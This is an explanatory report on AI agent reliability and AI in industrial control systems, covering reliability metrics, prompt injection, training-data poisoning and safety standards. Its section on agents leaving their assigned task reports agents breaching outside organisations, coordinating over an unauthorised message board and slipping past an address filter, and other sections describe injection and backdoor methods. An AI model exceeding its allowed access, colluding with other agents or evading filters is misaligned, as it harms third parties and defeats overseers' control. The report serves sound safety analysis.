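Two agents can both succeed in 80% of runs but have different scores. An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five runs on every task scores 0.36. An engineer may be able to keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails by restricting its operational design domain. Such restrictions don't help with the second agent, because it can fail on any task.

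With only five runs, chance raises the scores of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, not 0. The original formula had a worse problem. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result, until four readers pointed out the mistake.

### What improved

In the corrected results, the agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and their outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with 17% accuracy is more consistent than ten of the other 14, presumably because it keeps failing the same tasks. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers left safety out of this score because averaging could hide rare but serious violations.

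Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little, mostly on τ-bench. On GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Reliability also depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one.

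Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, but on GAIA the agents did not get better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help an operator decide which tasks a person should check.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare. The agents handled failing tools well, but this test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the test program retried a failed call up to three times, so only about one in ten injected faults reached the agent, affecting 2% of all calls. Rephrasing the request had a larger effect and reduced the agents' accuracy by 4% to 24%.

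None of these agents would qualify for even the lowest safety integrity level (SIL 1) if every failed task counted as a dangerous failure. SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands, and the most accurate agent failed one task in five. This comparison is harsh because benchmark designers choose tasks that are difficult for models, and most wrong answers harm nobody. Rule violations might be a fairer measure. The best agent broke a rule on about 1% of tasks, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

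The tests are also too small to reveal much about rare disasters. Running all 191 tasks the standard five times gives 955 runs. By the $3/T$ rule, an agent with no serious violations in those runs could still commit one in every 320 runs, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent evidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. An average severity score reveals little about the catastrophic ones.

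Rabanser and colleagues list other limitations. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. Another language model judged the violations and could be wrong. They chose settings that reduce randomness, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in practice.

They also answer the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable. They accept this for a perfect model but say that current models are far from perfect. This answer is good for an agent with 80% accuracy but weaker for safety functions, where a component has to be right nearly every time. An agent that succeeds in 99.9% of runs must have an outcome consistency of at least $0.998^2$, or 0.996, however its failures are distributed. Its score is therefore almost perfect even though it fails once in a thousand demands, a rate that would be barely acceptable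 for a reactor's protection system.

### The price of a higher success rate

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can handle. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fit a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% success rate.

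METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires limiting the model to tasks about a tenth as long. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

If an agent failed at a constant rate, like a radioactive atom with a half-life $h$, the longest task it could complete with probability $p$ would be $h \log_2(1/p)$. METR instead uses a logistic curve, which gives

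$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, $\beta$ is about 0.6. The two formulas agree at 50% and then diverge:

| Required success rate | Task length on METR's curve | Task length at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
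| 99% | 20 seconds | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks faulty. The $3/T$ rule also gives about 300 tasks. METR's whole set has about 230 tasks, which range in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

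METR's curve falls so early partly because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. When METR counted every attempt at a task of under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 almost doubled, while its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. People also fail trivial tasks, at a rate of between one in 200 and one in 100 according to research METR mentions. That rate is similar to the handbook values for human error.

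A constant failure rate makes it possible to compare an agent with an aircraft computer. For an agent with a half-life of 16 hours, the rate would be

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{16} \approx 0.043 \text{ failures per hour}$$

This is about 43 million times the limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour for a catastrophic failure condition.

The figure is only illustrative. METR's tasks are software tasks, and failing one is usually harmless. A person would need 16 hours, but agents usually work several times faster. Someone may also catch the error before it matters. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and even those below that point are highly uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) reports that its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when the organization introduced a new set of tasks.

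Agents also do not fail at a constant rate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so many of its failures were systematic. Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen.

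The 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the failure rate fell at the same pace, getting from a 16-hour half-life to the aircraft target would take 25 doublings, or about nine years. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long, and testers would have no practical way to confirm that an agent had met the target.

### Long tasks and shared mistakes

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability $s$, independently of the others, then all $n$ steps succeed with probability $s^n$:

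| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent can do better than this if it notices and fixes its mistakes. One that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors has the success rates in the second row. METR's original paper attributes part of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks. But an agent can repair an error only while the damage is reversible. An operator cannot take back a release of toxic gas the way a programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore adds recoverability to the properties that evaluators should measure in agents that act on their surroundings.

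An agent can also do worse, because an early mistake may affect everything that follows. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot invented facts and became hostile or emotional in long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

A designer might try to remove errors by letting several models vote. Suppose three models each get 10% of tasks wrong. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on

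$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of tasks. Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a 5% share of tasks that all three get wrong, and that the remaining errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on about 5.8% of tasks. With more voters, the first figure would approach zero, but the second could never fall below 5%.

Language models share many of their errors, much as the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and used different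 designs, so a designer who combines the best available models gets less protection against errors than if the models failed independently.

Models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer in multiple-choice questions than in open-ended tasks, where there are many ways to be wrong. If their wrong answers differ, the system can at least detect the disagreement and ask a person.

Taking the majority answer from several runs of one model helps only with its inconsistent failures. If the model succeeds on a task 80% of the time, the majority of five independent runs is right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help on tasks the model always fails, as GPT-5 did on a third of METR's tasks of that length.

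### Prompt injection and poisoned data

Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks from their tests. Princeton researchers used an earlier round of the same results in a submission on agent security to argue that agents are unreliable even without adversaries. An adversary can make agents much less reliable through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads so that the model follows them.

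*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. If an applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it, the model may do so. David C compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to run text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing the text to the database separately from the command. A language model has no such separation, because it processes its instructions and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next.

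He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and can only make it less likely and limit the harm. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". Most safety functions seem unable to tolerate that risk, and official advice for industrial plants is similar.

In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark of strong attacks run by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts, and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

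The success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a single attack on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat's summary. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. No attempts succeeded in a restricted programming environment. Newer models may resist better, but a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

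Developers have proposed many defences, such as filters that detect suspicious text, but these often work only against attackers who don't adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The NCSC author recommends relying on conventional software that restricts what the agent can do. He quotes a simple rule that an agent reading someone's material should have no more privileges than that person, so an agent that reads e-mails from strangers would have no access to sensitive tools.

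An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. Developers train language models on text from the internet, some of which anyone can write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included malicious documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The number hardly depended on the size of the model, even though the largest was trained on about 20 times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

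The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not show that more dangerous behaviour is as easy to plant, or that the result holds for the largest commercial models. But the result weakens the argument that a few bad documents will have no effect among billions of good ones. Statistical testing offers little protection, because a trigger known only to the attacker would almost never appear in a test.

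### Agents that leave their assigned task

An engineer analysing a pressure sensor can list nearly all the ways it can fail, because the sensor can only send readings. A reading can be missing, frozen, too high, too low or late. With a language-model agent that can write programs and use a network, the engineer also has to consider that it might break into another company's computers.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged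 more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

No component had broken in the usual sense. The agents worked on their task skilfully, but outside the limits that OpenAI had set. A reliability score based on completed tasks might even have been higher as a result. A designer who had used several of these agents as redundant checks on each other would have wrongly assumed that they could not communicate.

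Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In one case, a malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Britain's AI Security Institute has since measured how often such behaviour occurs in a simulation, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

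These rates do not carry over to ordinary use. The institute had switched off Astra's cybersecurity safeguards, and all these incidents occurred in hacking tests, where attacking computers is the task. An agent that schedules maintenance has much less reason to attack anything. But the results are good evidence that instructing an agent to stay within certain limits is not a dependable safeguard.

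Designers can instead enforce the limits outside the model, for example by cutting the agent off from the internet or giving it read-only access to a database. The barrier then becomes a safety function, and someone has to show how often it fails against an agent that may be trying to get around it. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on internet addresses during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

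## AI in power, water and industrial control

Industrial plants already use the kind of barriers that designers now want to put around AI agents. A boiler, for example, has a relief valve that opens when pressure gets too high, whatever the control computer is doing. Companies are adding AI to operational technology, the computers that control physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. They mostly add it outside these barriers. How safe this is depends on what the barriers can stop and whether anyone can still run the plant when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

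### The layers of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts its devices and networks into levels. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level:

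| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | None on the device, but its data can train models |
| 1 | Controllers that each regulate one process | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Screens and software for supervising a process | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the archive of measurements | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
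| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of exported plant data, detection of attacks |

In normal operation, a sensor measures the water level in a tank, a controller adjusts a valve to keep the level steady, and an operator at a screen decides what the level should be. The business network receives copies of the data for planning and billing.

Hazardous plants also have a safety shutdown system, separate from the control system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. It acts only when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Engineers keep it separate because a control system failure is often what makes a shutdown necessary. The separation can be weaker in practice than in the design. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant through the plant's network and installed malware on them. The owners discovered the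 attack because the controllers detected an error and shut the plant down.

### Where operators use AI

The guidance distinguishes between predictive models, which plants typically use at Levels 0 to 3, and language models, which they mostly use on business networks. It does not show how common these uses are. Reliable adoption figures for control systems are scarce, and a general survey of "AI use" in industry can count a forecasting model in the control room and a chatbot in the accounts department as the same thing.

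Grid operators in the United States and elsewhere have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. RAND also modelled three applications during one very cold week in Europe. In the model, software that adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Software that moves demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but hardly changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. The results show that large savings are possible in some uses, but a model of a single week can't show how much a typical operator would save.

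Operators still reserve many decisions for people, who normally approve changes to control logic, decide when to restart after a shutdown, and take over in an emergency. Federal rules require gas pipeline companies to rehearse a fallback to manual operation, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article based on US government documents. The joint agency guidance likewise advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

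### An AI that sets the chlorine dose

A hypothetical water plant illustrates what the layers do when an AI component goes wrong. The plant treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or 2 kilograms an hour. The water uses up half the chlorine. The remaining 1 milligram per litre, called the residual, keeps the water safe in the pipes. An AI optimiser uses temperature, flow and organic matter to predict how much chlorine the water will use up. It then corrects the dose using readings from an analyser that measures the residual as the water leaves the plant.

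Suppose dirt on the analyser makes its readings fall another 0.02 milligrams below the true value each day. The optimiser raises the dose to keep the reading at 1. After 50 days, the true residual is 2, but the operators' screen still shows 1. If the readings drift upward instead, the true residual is zero after 50 days, and the water leaves the plant with no protection against bacteria in the pipes.

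A conventional controller would make the same mistake. The optimiser could do better because it predicts how much chlorine the water uses up. If it predicts 1 milligram but the dose and the reading imply 2, it could alert the operators. But if engineers regularly retrain it on the plant's own data, it may learn to treat the drift as normal. CISA and its partners recommend both updating models with new data and checking their output with other sensors, and the checks are a necessary safeguard for the updates. The simplest check here is for an operator to test a sample by hand.

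Now suppose an attacker gets into the network and fixes the reading at 0.2. The optimiser raises the dose by 0.1 milligrams per litre every minute, and keeps going because the false reading never improves. After 20 minutes, the dose has doubled to 4 milligrams per litre. At that point, a hardwired switch on the chlorine line, set to trip at 4 kilograms an hour, cuts power to the pump. The attacker can't change the switch remotely because it has no software or network connection.

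However, the limit applies only to the chlorine flow, and the concentration also depends on the water flow. At night, when only 250 cubic metres of water an hour pass through the plant, 4 kilograms of chlorine an hour is a dose of 16 milligrams per litre. The attacker needs two hours and 20 minutes to reach that dose.

| Situation | Reading | Dose | True residual | Does the limit act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
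| Normal | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| Analyser reads 1 too low | 1 | 3 | 2 | no |
| Analyser reads 1 too high | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Attack by day | 0.2 | rises to 4 | 3 | yes, after 20 minutes |
| Attack by night | 0.2 | rises to 16 | 15 | yes, but far too late |

(All values are in milligrams per litre.)

The plant could close this gap by wiring a second analyser directly to the pump, so that it stops the pump when the residual exceeds 4. The second analyser should work on a different principle, because the same water would foul two identical ones at about the same rate.

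Too little chlorine is harder to guard against than too much. If an attacker makes the chlorine reading too high, the optimiser cuts the dose, and an upper limit on the dose has no effect. Stopping the dosing pump makes this worse because untreated water then flows out. The plant would have to close its outlet and supply the town from storage tanks, which may last only a few hours. Unlike a reactor, which can usually shut down and stay safe, a water plant has to keep supplying water.

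Attackers have broken into real water systems without having to deceive an AI model. In November 2023, attackers took over an internet-connected controller that still had its factory password at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Hammer cites a US government count of at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, including at least 34 at water and wastewater plants. In Muleshoe, Texas, attackers guessed a password in January 2024 and made a storage tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. According to Hammer, no cyberattack had delivered contaminated water to an American tap. An AI optimiser is probably not the weakest point in a plant with default passwords, but it gives an attacker who is already inside the system a way to cause harm without touching the pump controls.

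### Where the safety standards place AI

IEC 61508 has very little on AI. In the 2010 edition, one entry in a table of software design techniques advises against AI fault correction at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation at SIL 1. Developers can still use such a technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees. The entry covers programs that diagnose and correct faults while they run, and was probably written with older expert systems in mind. The standard has no comparable entry for a neural network that performs the safety function itself.

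ISO and IEC addressed this gap in a technical report, TR 5469, which provides information but sets no requirements. It appeared on 8 January 2024 and is still current, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The same text is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its drafters note that mature safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. They offer an example of a scheme that sorts each case in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI does:

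| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to stop the chlorine pump |
| A2 | In the safety system, cannot make decisions automatically | A network checks the second analyser for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that stops the pump |
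| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests tests for that program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The optimiser sets the dose |
| D | Outside it and separated well enough to have no effect | A model predicts how much chlorine to order |

The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but additional design and testing methods can compensate for the shortfall. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. One component can contain elements of different classes. For example, the software library that does a neural network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

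At Level D, any class is acceptable under the usual rules. At every other level, the model must have finished learning before it goes into service. Class I technology then follows existing standards, Class II must meet additional requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. The dosing optimiser might be a Class II component at Level C, because it is small and has a few physical inputs. A large language model is almost certainly Class III today, so it could be used only at Level D.

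The scheme is useful because it makes engineers state what the AI can affect before they argue about how good it is. But the hardest decision is whether a network belongs in Class II or Class III, which depends on whether the additional methods are sufficient. The scheme leaves this to be decided case by case.

Level C is easy to underestimate because a certificate for the safety function is valid only as long as the optimiser, which needs no certificate, makes dangerous demands rarely enough. Suppose the function that stops the chlorine pump fails on one demand in 1,000. Under IEC 61508, designers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If dangerous demands came at that rate, the safety function would fail to stop an overdose about once in 11,000 years. If the optimiser called for a dangerous dose once a month,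 the same safety function would fail to stop an overdose about once in 83 years.

Developers can test a SIL 1 claim, which takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous demand. 100 plants can collect these hours in about four months. A supplier could do this by letting the optimiser recommend doses while the old controller still runs the pumps. The test would miss some errors, because doses that aren't applied can't affect the next reading. A new version of the software would also need a new test.

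### Successors and the railway amendment

A group is now turning TR 5469 into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the group combines experts from the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety. The scope is still AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system controlled by AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Part 1 contains requirements that developers are to use together with existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence* by DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 gives guidance. Part 3 gives examples and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

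Part 3 of the series was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A committee draft is an early stage, so the full series will probably not be available before 2027.

Railway engineers have been more cautious. The European railway software standard, EN 50716, lists AI and machine learning in its table of design techniques. It makes no recommendation for or against them at "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1, and is more restrictive at higher grades. Developers had misunderstood this entry, so the standard's committee drafted an amendment, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces in part. National committees could comment on the draft from 3 April to 26 June 2026, with publication planned for April 2027.

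The amendment adds explanations but no new technical requirements. The committee gives four problems that it isn't yet confident anyone can solve:

- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse
- checking that the model has learned the right function
- dealing with adversarial attacks and with models that don't learn true causes

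The draft also clarifies that the table applies to software that runs on the railway, and not directly to tools that help developers write it. A developer could therefore use a language model to draft code for a signalling system, subject to the standard's other rules on tools, even though putting a neural network into that system would be very hard to justify. The distinction is sensible because reviewers can read generated code, trace it to requirements and measure how much of it the tests run. The committee warns that if the supplier of a cloud-based tool changes the model, engineers may be unable to reproduce their work, so they should record the version and consider keeping a local copy. Trains stay in service for decades, much longer than AI companies have so far kept any model available.

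### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance from CISA and its partners is the most detailed official advice on AI in operational technology so far. CISA and Australia's cyber agency wrote it in collaboration with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It gives plant owners four principles. First, they should understand AI and its risks, and train their staff accordingly. Second, they should consider whether AI is the right solution, since an established technology may do the job. Third, they should decide who is responsible for the AI system and test it away from the plant, then on realistic equipment. Fourth, they should build in human oversight and a way for the system to fail safely.

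The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because such models may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. They also list prompt injection as a risk. An operator could still ask a language model to summarise a maintenance manual, but the agencies warn that a wrong summary can also lead to an unsafe decision.

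They assume in their fail-safe measures that the AI will sometimes fail. Owners should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also add AI failures to their existing safety procedures and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI. The water plant could keep its old rule, which sets the chlorine dose in fixed proportion to the flow, and switch back to it whenever the optimiser's dose differs from the rule's dose by more than half. In the daytime attack, the dose would stop rising after ten minutes, at 3 milligrams per litre.

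The agencies also want the plant to send copies of its measurements out to the AI system, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the control network. This works well for maintenance forecasts, but an optimiser that sets the dose can't be protected this way because it has to send commands back.

Human oversight is the weakest of the measures. The agencies recommend it for important actions but acknowledge that, when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice. An operator might notice a rising chlorine dose within 20 minutes, but protection equipment on a power grid acts in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each action.

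False alarms make oversight even harder. In the agencies' example, a company wants a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and reduces downtime by 25%. Suppose the company has 100 generators, and one fails in a typical month. A model that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy generators would produce about 0.9 correct alerts and five false ones a month. Only about 15% of its alerts would be right, and maintenance staff might soon stop taking them seriously. This is why the agencies recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

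Owners should also ask suppliers for a list of the software and AI models in each product, and find out where the models run and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. Suppliers should tell customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice. Operators should be able to turn AI features off, which is probably the most valuable of these measures because some industrial devices now arrive with AI built in.

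The guidance is voluntary and sets no failure rates, so a company could follow all of it and still not know how often its AI component fails. The agencies concede that AI may not meet the safety standards plants need, that current AI standards are mostly written for office systems, and that methods for explaining a model's decisions may not be adequate for a plant.

### What NIST is planning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to adapt its voluntary framework for managing AI risks into a more specific "profile" for critical infrastructure, described in *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). The profile is meant to cover requirements such as predictable behaviour, resistance to attack, and gradual rather than sudden loss of function, and to help operators state their requirements in terms that developers can act on. NIST does not appear to have published a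 draft since the note came out in April 2026, but it has set up a group through which companies and researchers can comment.

The note is more optimistic about AI than the joint guidance. NIST's stated aim is to give operators more confidence to deploy AI agents and tools. Its examples include an agent that responds to cyberattacks on its own, within tested limits, and a system that keeps a process stable with "verifiable performance guarantees". Verifiers can prove such properties for small networks with few inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, but only if engineers can also describe the physical process accurately. The evidence would not support a profile that treats these examples as ready for general use.

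NIST is also revising its general guide to securing operational technology. In September it published a draft, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), with comments due by 30 November. The NSA has published guidance on "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and message as if an attacker were already inside the network. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports the agency's view that AI in these systems creates new points of attack and that attackers use AI to find weaknesses faster.

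### Savings, skills and suppliers

Operators want AI partly for financial reasons and partly for speed and staffing. A model can compare thousands of measurements every second and may detect a failing bearing weeks before a person would hear it. Grids also have to balance supply and demand faster than people can respond, and many utilities have few staff. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes a senior US energy official on small rural utilities "where you have one person working on IT". Such a utility could benefit a lot from a system that monitors the equipment at night, but it's also the least able to follow the joint guidance's advice to test that system, negotiate with its supplier and maintain a fallback.

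The fallback often depends on manual skills. After the attack near Aliquippa, the operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose these skills, the problem that Bainbridge described. By the HEART values, a crew that has not run the plant by hand for years will have an error probability between 0.02 (routine work) and 0.55 (an unfamiliar task done at speed). A plant could switch the optimiser off for one shift a month to keep its operators in practice. With three shifts a day, it would lose about 1% of the optimiser's savings, which seems worthwhile to keep the fallback working.

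Dependence on a few suppliers is harder for an individual plant to fix. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that operators of American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to protect it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, and AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI needs power, water and communications to work. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. Pendleton and colleagues conclude that utilities and governments should strengthen their systems now, before changes become too expensive.

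The comparison with the internet is convincing, because the factory-default passwords found at water plants show how long such early decisions can last. The claim that AI is becoming essential to running the grid is harder to assess. Most of the uses in the joint guidance are forecasts, warnings and recommendations, which a plant can do without for a while. That also supports the point about timing, since a company can still insist on an off switch and a manual fallback before it depends on the AI.

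Shared software could also endanger a grid without any failure in a power station. Suppose 20,000 large buildings use the same AI to control their heating, and each can change its demand by 100 kilowatts. A faulty update that turned up the heating everywhere at once would add 2,000 megawatts of demand, more than any single nuclear reactor produces. Grid operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they may not have planned for a surge like this. Nobody would have certified the software as a safety function, because a heating controller in one building isn't safety-critical.

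Separate AI systems may also interact badly. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, gradually increasing the number of operators with AI. The whole grid's performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected decisions of those with it. The simulations were described in a working paper, and real operators might adapt, but testing each operator's AI separately would not reveal this risk.

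## The European Union's AI Act and its technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, makes reliability and security legal duties for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, whereas the joint guidance on AI in industrial plants is voluntary. Companies that fail to comply with the Act could face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act doesn't cover missile warning.

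The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them and changed several other rules.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Under the AI Act's amended definition, a component is a "safety component" if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience or improves efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

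Under the failure test, an AI system can be a safety component even if its manufacturer says it has another purpose. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives an example from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Even if the manufacturer describes the system purely as a way to save gas, it is a safety component because a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

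An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. First, it can be a safety component of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device, or be such a product itself, if that law requires an independent assessment of the product. Second, it can have a use listed in an annex to the Act. Most of the listed uses concern people's rights, such as screening job applicants, but the list also includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

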